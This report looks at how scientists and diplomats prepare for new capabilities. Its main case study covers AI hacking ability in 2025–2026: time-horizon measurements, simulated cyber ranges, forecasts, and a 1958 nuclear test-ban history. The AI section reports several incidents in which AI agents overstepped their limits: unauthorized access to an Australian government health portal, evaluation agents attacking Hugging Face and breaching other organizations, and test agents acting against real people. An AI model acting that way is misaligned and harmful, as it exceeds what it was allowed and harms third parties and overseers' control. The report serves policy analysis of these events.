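# How scientists and diplomats can prepare for new AI capabilities before rules are needed

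## What early coordination is and why its timing is hard

Early coordination is the work that governments, scientists and companies do on a new technical capability before anyone needs rules for it. It can produce something as small as a shared definition or a list of phone numbers, or as large as a worldwide monitoring network. This report is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who build or study these models can often see a new ability coming months or years before a foreign ministry has to deal with it, but states usually start talking only once they have to. The problem is older than AI. In arms control and biology, scientists have warned of new capabilities early, and diplomats have used the time this gave them well, badly or not at all.

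### Who takes part, and what each of them knows

A science adviser is a scientist, or a board of scientists, who informs a government, a treaty body or the UN about technical matters. Foreign ministries were late to appoint them. The US State Department created the post of Science and Technology Adviser in 2000, and the British Foreign Office appointed its first Chief Scientific Adviser, David Clary, in 2009, according to *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Some treaty bodies have standing boards of scientists, and the UN Secretary-General has a Scientific Advisory Board with members from inside and outside governments (Gual Soler, *Anticipatory Science Diplomacy*, 2025). Advisers know which results have held up, where specialists disagree, and whom to ask.

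Diplomats know other states well enough to tell what a delegation's instructions allow, which wording a government has already refused, and whether a proposal would fare better in a year. But, as the Royal Society and the AAAS stress in *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), diplomats pursue the interests of a nation or an institution while scientists seek knowledge, and the two aims can conflict. For example, scientists generally gain from publishing a result that a defence ministry would prefer to keep secret. Their timescales differ too, since policymakers tend to put an immediate emergency ahead of a slow one.

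AI developers, the companies that train frontier models, can test a model before its release and know what they plan to train next. Governments once held most of the comparable knowledge about nuclear weapons. The Royal Society and the AAAS call the move of such control into private hands a massive shift, and they report that some companies now discuss emerging technologies with foreign governments without their own country's diplomats. Denmark responded to the companies' growing power in 2017 by opening a "tech embassy" in Palo Alto, California. However, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, describes immense uncertainty about future risks and uses of AI "even among developers themselves".

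A warning is therefore of little use if only one group knows about it. The developer who has seen a worrying test result needs an adviser who can judge it, and the adviser needs a diplomat who knows whether any other state would act on it. The Royal Society and the AAAS want advisers to be clear about what they do not know and to leave decisions to policymakers. Advice and decisions are hard to separate in early coordination, because an adviser who tells a minister that a danger deserves a meeting this year has already begun to recommend a policy.

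These people meet in three kinds of talks, which differ in whether the participants can commit their governments. Track 1 talks are between officials, track 2 talks are between private experts, and track 1.5 talks include both. Private experts can try out an idea that no official delegation could risk proposing, but they cannot bind a government to it. In 2010 the Royal Society said that track 2 works only if the outside experts remain credible and influential and officials take notice of them. When American and Soviet academicians met during the Cold War, both sides openly acknowledged that they would report back to their political leaders.

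### Science diplomacy: the scheme of 2010 and its revision

Science diplomacy is the use of scientific knowledge and contacts in relations between states, and of diplomacy in scientific cooperation. The Royal Society and the AAAS divided it in 2010 into three roles:

- *Science in diplomacy* is scientific advice on foreign policy, such as a briefing before a negotiation.
- *Diplomacy for science* is the help that diplomats give to international research, for instance to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor too costly for any one country.
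- *Science for diplomacy* is scientific cooperation for the sake of better relations between states. SESAME, a research facility in Jordan that produces intense light for experiments, has both Israel and Iran among its founding members.

In November 2023 a roundtable still found these three pillars useful but in need of some clarification, according to its published summary, the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy*. Fifteen months later the two bodies replaced them with two broader headings, "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science". They did so partly because people mixed up the similar names and many activities fitted more than one pillar, and partly because the politics had changed. In 2010 the Royal Society wrote that scientific values "are the same the world over". By 2025 science had become a cause of rivalry, and the United States and China had left AI and semiconductors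 out of their renewed science agreement. Under the new headings, both a treaty that funds a laboratory and sanctions that cut one off count as diplomacy impacting science.

The revision is more realistic than the original but not much tidier. The Royal Society and the AAAS now place scientific cooperation that improves relations under "science impacting diplomacy". Track 2 talks were an example of such cooperation in 2010, yet the two organizations now discuss them under "diplomacy impacting science". Gual Soler reports that the European Union instead added a fourth role, "diplomacy in science", for scientific institutions that act as diplomats on their own behalf.

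The older terms are still useful for early coordination because they separate two jobs that the same person often does. A scientist who briefs a negotiator about a new model is doing science in diplomacy. If she also keeps in touch with colleagues in a rival state, that is science for diplomacy. Her briefing has to be blunt about the evidence, but being blunt in public may damage the trust that her contact with those colleagues depends on.

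### Four ways of looking ahead

Anticipation means working out what a technology may soon be able to do and preparing for several possible outcomes. It is the founding idea of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation that promotes "anticipatory science diplomacy". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 paper on the wider movement for responsible innovation, Genus and Stirling distinguish anticipation, which explores possibilities, from prediction. Negotiators need some of both, and can use each for different things. For example, a diplomat might wonder whether to propose talks on AI systems that could run a chemistry laboratory unattended.

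Horizon scanning is a broad search for developments that might matter later. Nina Fedoroff, the State Department's adviser at the time of the Royal Society's 2010 report, counted it among her priorities. A scan gives diplomats a topic and a reason to ask questions, but not a date or probability for the development.

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable estimate of what AI systems will be able to do. For example, a forecast might give an even chance that some system will carry out a named set of syntheses without human help by the end of 2029. This gives diplomats a date to plan around and, unlike a list of possibilities, lets them check later how accurate the forecaster was.

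Scenarios are detailed stories about what might follow. In one, an unattended laboratory leaks a poison near a border and the neighbouring state suspects an attack. Even if nobody expects this to happen, a delegation that plays it through may discover that it has no one to call at night, or that the draft text does not define an accident.

In a scientific assessment, many experts tell governments what is known, disputed and unknown. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Its thousands of volunteer scientists review existing research and record differing views, but do no new research for it. Rival delegations can start from such a text without having to accept each other's experts. However, a review of existing research takes time to write and is mostly about the past.

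Confusing the types does harm. A minister who reads an item from a horizon scan as a forecast may rush, and one who reads "unknown" in an assessment as "unlikely" may do nothing. Several participants in the discussions behind the ITU report called for worldwide horizon scanning and shared early warning. Those measures would identify topics earlier, but they would not be enough to predict when each development will arrive.

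### The Collingridge dilemma

Even good foresight leaves a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But, as Genus and Stirling quote him, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Late control is hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Investments, habits and interests have grown up around the technology by then, and the people who hold them resist change.

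Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later, rather than trying to forecast better. In his view, decision-makers should keep several technical options open, choose low fixed costs where they cannot tell what a mistake would cost to repair, and keep monitoring a technology after it is established. He preferred systems made of many small units to a few huge ones, even though this gives up some economies of scale. He also warned of a "hedging circle", in which energy planners expect demand to grow and build more supply to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast then seems to have been right. Forecasts of an AI race could work in the same way if states build faster because they believe them. For diplomats, Collingridge's advice would favour a reporting channel that the parties can amend by an exchange of letters, rather than a treaty that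 every parliament must ratify again when it changes.

The main criticism of the Collingridge dilemma is that its distinctions are too sharp. Critics have read Collingridge as separating technology from society, as though an invention's effects were fixed from the start and only had to be discovered. Some also reject the simple division into early and late, because developers and users settle much of what a technology does in between, while they are still working out what it is for. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side, which answers the criticism about society better than the one about timing. Frontier AI arguably has a long middle period, because companies release one model after another and each release is a new chance to change the terms. But customers also build on each release, so the technology can become entrenched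 as fast as those chances arise.

Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not explain how to determine who is affected by a technology, or how those people would gain real influence over decisions. Among states, this becomes a dispute about who takes part in the decisions.

### A simple test of timing

The dilemma explains why timing is hard but gives no way to tell whether a particular effort came too late. Four terms help. The *date of need* is the date on which a capability arrives or, where it already exists, on which states are ready to negotiate about it. *Warning time* runs from the first documented scientific warning to the date of need. *Start delay* runs from that same warning to the first official meeting of states or their experts on the matter, and *preparation time* from that meeting to a working instrument, such as a monitoring network, a reporting channel or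 an agreed rule. Preparation is in time only if

start delay + preparation time ≤ warning time.

In an invented example, scientists publish a warning in January 2030 and the capability arrives in January 2032, so the warning time is 24 months. Officials first meet in November 2030, after a delay of 10 months, and need another 30 months of preparation to set up a reporting channel, which opens in May 2033. Delay and preparation add up to 40 months, so the channel opens 16 months late. Even if officials had met on the day of the warning, it would have opened six months late, because the preparation took longer than the warning time. They would also have had to shorten the preparation, for example by having private experts draft the technical parts beforehand.

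Preparation times of that length are realistic. According to the ITU, one international standard for managing AI risks took four to five years to develop. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called that far too long. With 24 months' warning, a standard that takes four years would be two years late even if work started at once.

Cryptographers use a similar sum. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, considers future machines that could break today's encryption. His rule adds the years for which data must stay secret to the years needed to replace the encryption. If the total exceeds the years until such a machine exists, there is reason to worry. The secrecy period matters because an eavesdropper can store a message now and read it later. The weakest part of the sum is the time remaining, because for a future threat it is a forecast,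 and any error in it carries over into the answer.

The timing test is a simplification devised for this report to compare nine very different cases on one scale. Historians can disagree about which document was the first real warning. A capability may reach one laboratory years before it reaches many, and deciding when states were ready to negotiate takes judgement. The test also ignores the quality of a rule, so a good rule that arrives a month late fails where a useless early one would pass.

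### Two opposed worries

People who fear late action can cite cases collected by the European Environment Agency, in which officials had early warnings of a hazard to health or the environment and did not act. According to a summary on PreventionWeb, a UN site on disaster risk, the agency's 2013 volume describes companies that hid or ignored evidence and scientists who played down risks, sometimes under pressure. New technologies also spread around the world faster than they used to, which leaves less time to recognise harm. But the agency chose most of its cases because the warnings had proved right, so they cannot show how often warnings prove wrong.

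The opposite worry is acting too early. Critics of precaution, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that rules against small or imaginary risks sacrifice the economic, environmental and health benefits of whatever they restrict. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 volume, checked 88 alleged cases of needless regulation against later science. About a third involved real risks, and the evidence was still inconclusive for another third. Only four were confirmed false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The harm from these four was mainly economic, but the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

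Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but they use a strict definition. They count a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist, so unresolved cases are never counted. With AI, governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma: acting early risks useless or harmful rules, while waiting for firm evidence risks acting too late. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases could not measure all of the risk of acting early, because a rule can address a real danger and still be the wrong rule.

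## AI and cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026: the forecasts and the governments' response

At the start of 2025, the best AI models failed most professional hacking exercises. By December 2026, two newer models could take over a hardened, simulated company network without human help. Meanwhile, governments had to decide whether to act on forecasts or wait for firmer evidence. The timeline is unusually well documented because forecasters had published numerical predictions in advance and a government laboratory tested the models throughout.

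### How a government laboratory measures hacking ability

Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Developers let it test many of their models before release, under voluntary agreements. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by the time it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public survey of the field. In its announcement of the survey, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government said the aim was to understand AI systems as they evolve, "not after the fact".

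AISI's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can finish on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American developer Anthropic released in September 2025, the time horizon was 16 minutes.

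In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported in May that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

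Leaving out any one model changes the figure of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0. The tasks are a greater weakness, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare new models with old ones. The cap makes the models look weaker than they are, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

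A real attack also requires many such steps in a row, so AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a later version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second range that the model had failed to complete in April. A rule that applied only when a company announced a new model would not have covered this improvement.

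Neither range had defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which somebody had already gained access. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, is better protected, and its designers planted no route in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

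AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test, no human defenders watched the network, and a set-up error gave the models an easier start than intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

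AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If horizons double every 4.7 months, they more than double in the time it takes to prepare such a test.

### What a change of rate does to a plan

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. AISI's November estimate of a doubling time of 8 months therefore implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, and its February estimate of 4.7 months implies a factor of about 5.9. If the February estimate is right, a negotiator who planned on the November one would underestimate growth by a factor of two after one year and more than four after two.

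For diplomats, the forecasting error matters most for scheduling. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to eight hours takes a thirtyfold improvement, or about 4.9 doublings. A government counting from September 2025 would have expected models to complete eight-hour tasks around the end of 2028 at the slower rate (39 months) or in August 2027 at the faster rate (23 months). Mythos Preview was completing them by May 2026. Six tasks are too few to measure a horizon exactly, but a delegation that had planned to finish its talks in 2028 would have been about two years late.

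A plan that depended on a measured result, such as the first time a model completed a cyber range, would not have had to change after either revision. The parties would have had to agree on who would do the measuring, and whoever did it would have needed access to the models.

Developers can gain some time by restricting access to their best models, but probably not much, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes a study of hacking tasks in which the most recent open-weight model, GLM-5, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since found a smaller one. Keeping a dangerous model private may therefore give diplomats about half a year before anyone can download a similar one.

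### How the forecasters did

Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. One question was about Cybench, a set of exercises from professional hacking competitions, on which the best AI score was then 35 percent. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62 percent, but the best score reached 82 percent. This underestimate did not reflect general caution about AI progress, since the same people were almost exactly right about tests of mathematics and machine-learning research and somewhat too optimistic about a test of software repair, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

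A few dozen of the forecasters had explained their answers. Some thought the exercises looked hard, so they did not assume the existing trend would continue. Many expected developers not to publicise high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They misjudged how companies would behave rather than what the technology could do, and a diplomat might have predicted that behaviour better.

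The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. In spring 2026 it asked about a time horizon for software tasks that the research non-profit METR measures, also at 80 percent success. The highest value on 20 April was 1.5 hours. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had occurred within three weeks.

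Extending the current trend would have given a higher forecast. AISI puts the doubling time of METR's measure at 4.2 months, which implies a horizon of about six hours by the end of December and eight hours early in 2027. The median expert expected eight hours only by 2030. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it had not begun when they answered.

Forecasters disagree partly about which trend to extend. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose head complained about slow standards, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. As an example, it cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 about a software engineering test. That does not answer AISI's finding, because the two models that broke AISI's trend did so on hacking tasks. The Forum's members also sell these models, so they may have an interest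 in describing progress as steady, which sounds less alarming than a sudden jump.

People also disagree about how test scores translate into real-world harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Slow progress means capable assistants, and rapid progress means machines that match or surpass the best humans. The experts therefore expect this large difference in capability to raise losses by only about half, which implies that losses would not double each time hacking ability does.

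Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to this uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. A minister who receives only the median forecast learns about neither. Shared evidence can help reduce disagreement. In a related exercise, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the results of a trial. But they had also seen each other's forecasts, which may lead people to converge on a wrong answer.

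### The institutes' network and its limits

Governments already had a place to share such evidence. In November 2024, a group of them founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its current members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement*, the founders planned joint tests and common methods, and promised to share their most relevant research results "as appropriate".

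Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Institutes learn from such tests to measure in the same way, so that researchers in Nairobi can interpret a result from Singapore as it was meant.

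In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasized the dropped word. Britain became the coordinator. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. Three months earlier, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step range. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model and making results comparable, but governments also need to know whom to tell and what to do after an alarming result.

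The network has no Chinese member, and it cannot require developers to hand over models or members to share what they find. Sharing findings about hacking is particularly difficult. In an essay for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would still withhold sensitive cyber data and details of how to get round safeguards. This is sensible, since such material would help attackers, but it means that members without their own access to the models learn least about hacking, which is the subject they most need help with.

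### What happened in 2026

Most of the 2026 incidents involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on an Australian government health data portal. Australian officials disclosed this on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

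On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it explained in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The ability was no surprise because, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* points out, AISI had found two models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, consistently able to take over a simulated company network.

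Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations in evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). In August AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI was supposed to supply governments with evidence, but the pause stopped some of its most relevant work in the weeks when they most wanted it.

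The first forceful official act came before any of these incidents was public. On 12 June, the week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two days before the order, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed a survey in which the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. The order came close to meeting that description but did not count, because the models had already been released.

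By 4 August the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Microsoft, Google and xAI had already agreed in May to let American and British government testers examine their models before release (IT Pro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*).

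In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The table lists these events alongside the forecasts and measurements. Its earliest entry devoted to hacking is a chapter in the AI 2027 project's *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The chapter covers AI's future abilities in hacking and cyberwarfare.

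| Date | Kind | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | Forecast | Survey median of 62% on Cybench by the end of the year (result: 82%) | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Forecast | Publication of a forecast on AI hacking and cyberwarfare | Dean |
| November 2025 | Measurement | Doubling time of 8 months | AISI |
| February 2026 | Measurement | Doubling time of 4.7 months, at first an internal estimate | AISI |
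| April 2026 | Measurement | First model completes the 32-step range | AISI |
| May 2026 | Official act | Three more developers agree to tests by the US and UK governments | IT Pro |
| 8 May 2026 | Measurement | Software horizon of 3.1 hours, against an expert forecast of 3.4 for December | Forecasting Research Institute |
| June 2026 | Incident | OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal; public on 23 September | CNA |
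| 12 June 2026 | Official act | US export-control directive on two Anthropic models | National Law Review |
| 11–13 July 2026 | Incident | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face; public on 16 July | OpenAI |
| 30 July 2026 | Incident | Anthropic discloses breaches of three organizations | Anadolu Agency |
| 4 August 2026 | Official act | Report that the White House has finalized voluntary tests of hacking ability | Stanciuc |
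| August 2026 | Incident | AISI reports that its test agents acted against real people | AISI |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Official act | UN Security Council hears OpenAI and Anthropic; the US and China announce a channel for AI incidents | CNA for the Council |
| 24 September 2026 | Official act | Report that the US has asked developers to withhold new models from AISI | CNA |
| 11 October 2026 | Official act | Report that the US has reversed the request | The Straits Times |
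| 1 December 2026 | Measurement | Two models solve AISI's hardest range | AISI |

### Why governments were late

For the timing test, a reasonable date of need is April 2026, when a model first took over a whole simulated network. Dean's forecast came 12 months earlier, which is the warning time. States first dealt with the matter together in late September 2026, at the Security Council and in the announcement by the United States and China. The start delay was therefore 17 months from the forecast. States started five months after the date of need, so even an instrument that needed no preparation would have been late.

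Other dates are defensible. AISI was already tracking hacking ability in 2023, and counting that as the warning lengthens the warning time and the start delay equally. If the founding of the institutes' network in 2024 counts as the first meeting, there was no start delay before Dean's forecast, and all the lost time was in preparation. The date of need could also be July 2026, because the Hugging Face attack was on a real company, but the delay would still exceed the warning time by two months.

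Perhaps the decision-makers had not read the forecasts. This is hard to believe of Britain and the United States, since both had government bodies whose job was to test the models. It is more plausible for foreign ministries elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 73 percent of respondents called themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent with technical developments in AI.

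Officials may also have read the forecasts and not believed them, and in 2025 they had some reason not to. The loudest warnings came from companies with models to sell, and the great majority of the expert panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of those companies predicted. A study by RAND, an American research institute, had also found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. RAND reversed its view in June 2026, when *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the models of that April had made hacking abilities much more widely available. Some sceptics still thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. Distrust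 explains much of the inaction in 2025 but less of it after April 2026, because by then a government laboratory with no model to sell had published its own results.

Lack of access to the models held back everyone except the Americans. Britain's AISI had the best connections of any foreign tester, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. But it did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any arrangement is, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister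 says*. Lack of access cannot explain why the United States, which had more access than anyone, took no part in a common response until September.

Conflicting interests explain that better than ignorance or distrust of the forecasts, neither of which would make governments act quickly alone but slowly together. The June directive shows that Washington could act within days of a release when it acted alone. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders*. The two sides had already fallen out over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the motives for the order are hard to separate. The stated reason for the request to keep models from British testers was that US systems should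 be safe before partners received the models, but the request still put a national advantage ahead of a shared measurement.

The reversal in October and the new channel with China suggest that interests can change, and both came after the incidents had become public. In the CFR survey, more than 70 percent of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9 percent thought it would have minimal consequences. A shorter summary by Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes an accident as "the most likely trigger for change". The full results don't support a claim that strong, because respondents rated the effect of a binding treaty about as highly. The sample was also narrow, since 84 percent of those who gave details lived in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older.

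Because the survey closed before the incidents became public, the months that followed are a fair, if early, test of the respondents' expectations. The incidents led to talks between governments, but by December these had produced no common rule on AI hacking. This also fits the respondents' more pessimistic forecast, in which more than 80 percent expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. In September, after the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had proposed a single set of global principles, President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 30 November, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he hopes for a global agreement.

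## The nuclear test ban: seismologists who built the monitoring system before the treaty

In 2026 governments had good measurements of AI hacking ability but no agreed way to act on them. Diplomats who wanted to ban nuclear tests in 1958 were in nearly the opposite position. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to send experts to a conference, but scientists had data from only one fully contained underground explosion. The UN adopted a complete ban in 1996. For the twenty years before that, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to design and test a system to monitor such a ban.

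### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The one explosion was Rainier, an American test in Nevada on 19 September 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). All the radioactive material stayed underground, so distant observers could have detected the test only by its seismic waves. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that stations had detected the waves no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a recording made in Alaska. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), even that recording was weak evidence, because the Alaskan instrument had recorded numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours.

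In April 1958 an American government panel reported that 24 stations inside the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, although the Soviet Union had threatened to boycott it shortly before, as Time's *Conferences* reported. The West sent a single team from four countries and the East sent four delegations, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

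The experts readily agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismogram. The British proposed 160 to 170 control posts, each with about ten seismometers. This network would identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small share of those as weak as a one-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to examine the other 10 percent of the stronger events on site. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these unidentified events a year, and American experts about 100.

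The final report recommended 170 to 180 posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The final report did not settle the number of inspections. Its estimate of "twenty to 100" ambiguous earthquakes a year, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, just used the Soviet and American figures as the ends of a range.

The agreement lasted about two months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, the Hardtack II series, and found them much harder to detect than the experts had assumed. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, presented the new data to senior officials. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts in Geneva, told them the new data were considerably more reliable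 than the Rainier data. But Time reported that the Soviet negotiators had by then adopted the 180-station system as their own and for months would not listen to the new evidence.

Each side had a case. The Americans had better data. The Soviet Union could point to a report that American experts had signed only weeks before, and every additional ambiguous event was a reason to send foreign inspectors onto its territory. The experts had made the dispute worse by declaring a workable control system feasible as well as estimating what instruments could detect. Correcting the estimate therefore also meant reopening a political agreement.

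In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nobody built the planned control posts. Console compared the plan with other networks and thinks it would have allowed worldwide monitoring down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4, which means detecting ground motion ten times smaller.

### A mandate that left out the politics

Seismologists kept working on the problem, and in 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a study by specialists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. The specialists judged that 50 to 100 high-quality stations could monitor underground tests effectively. Explosions of ten kilotons or more would be easy to detect anywhere, but those below one kiloton would be difficult to detect, especially if a state muffled them using a technique called decoupling.

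Experts also met from time to time at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating body that later became the Conference on Disarmament. After the July 1973 meeting, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate and a fixed agenda.

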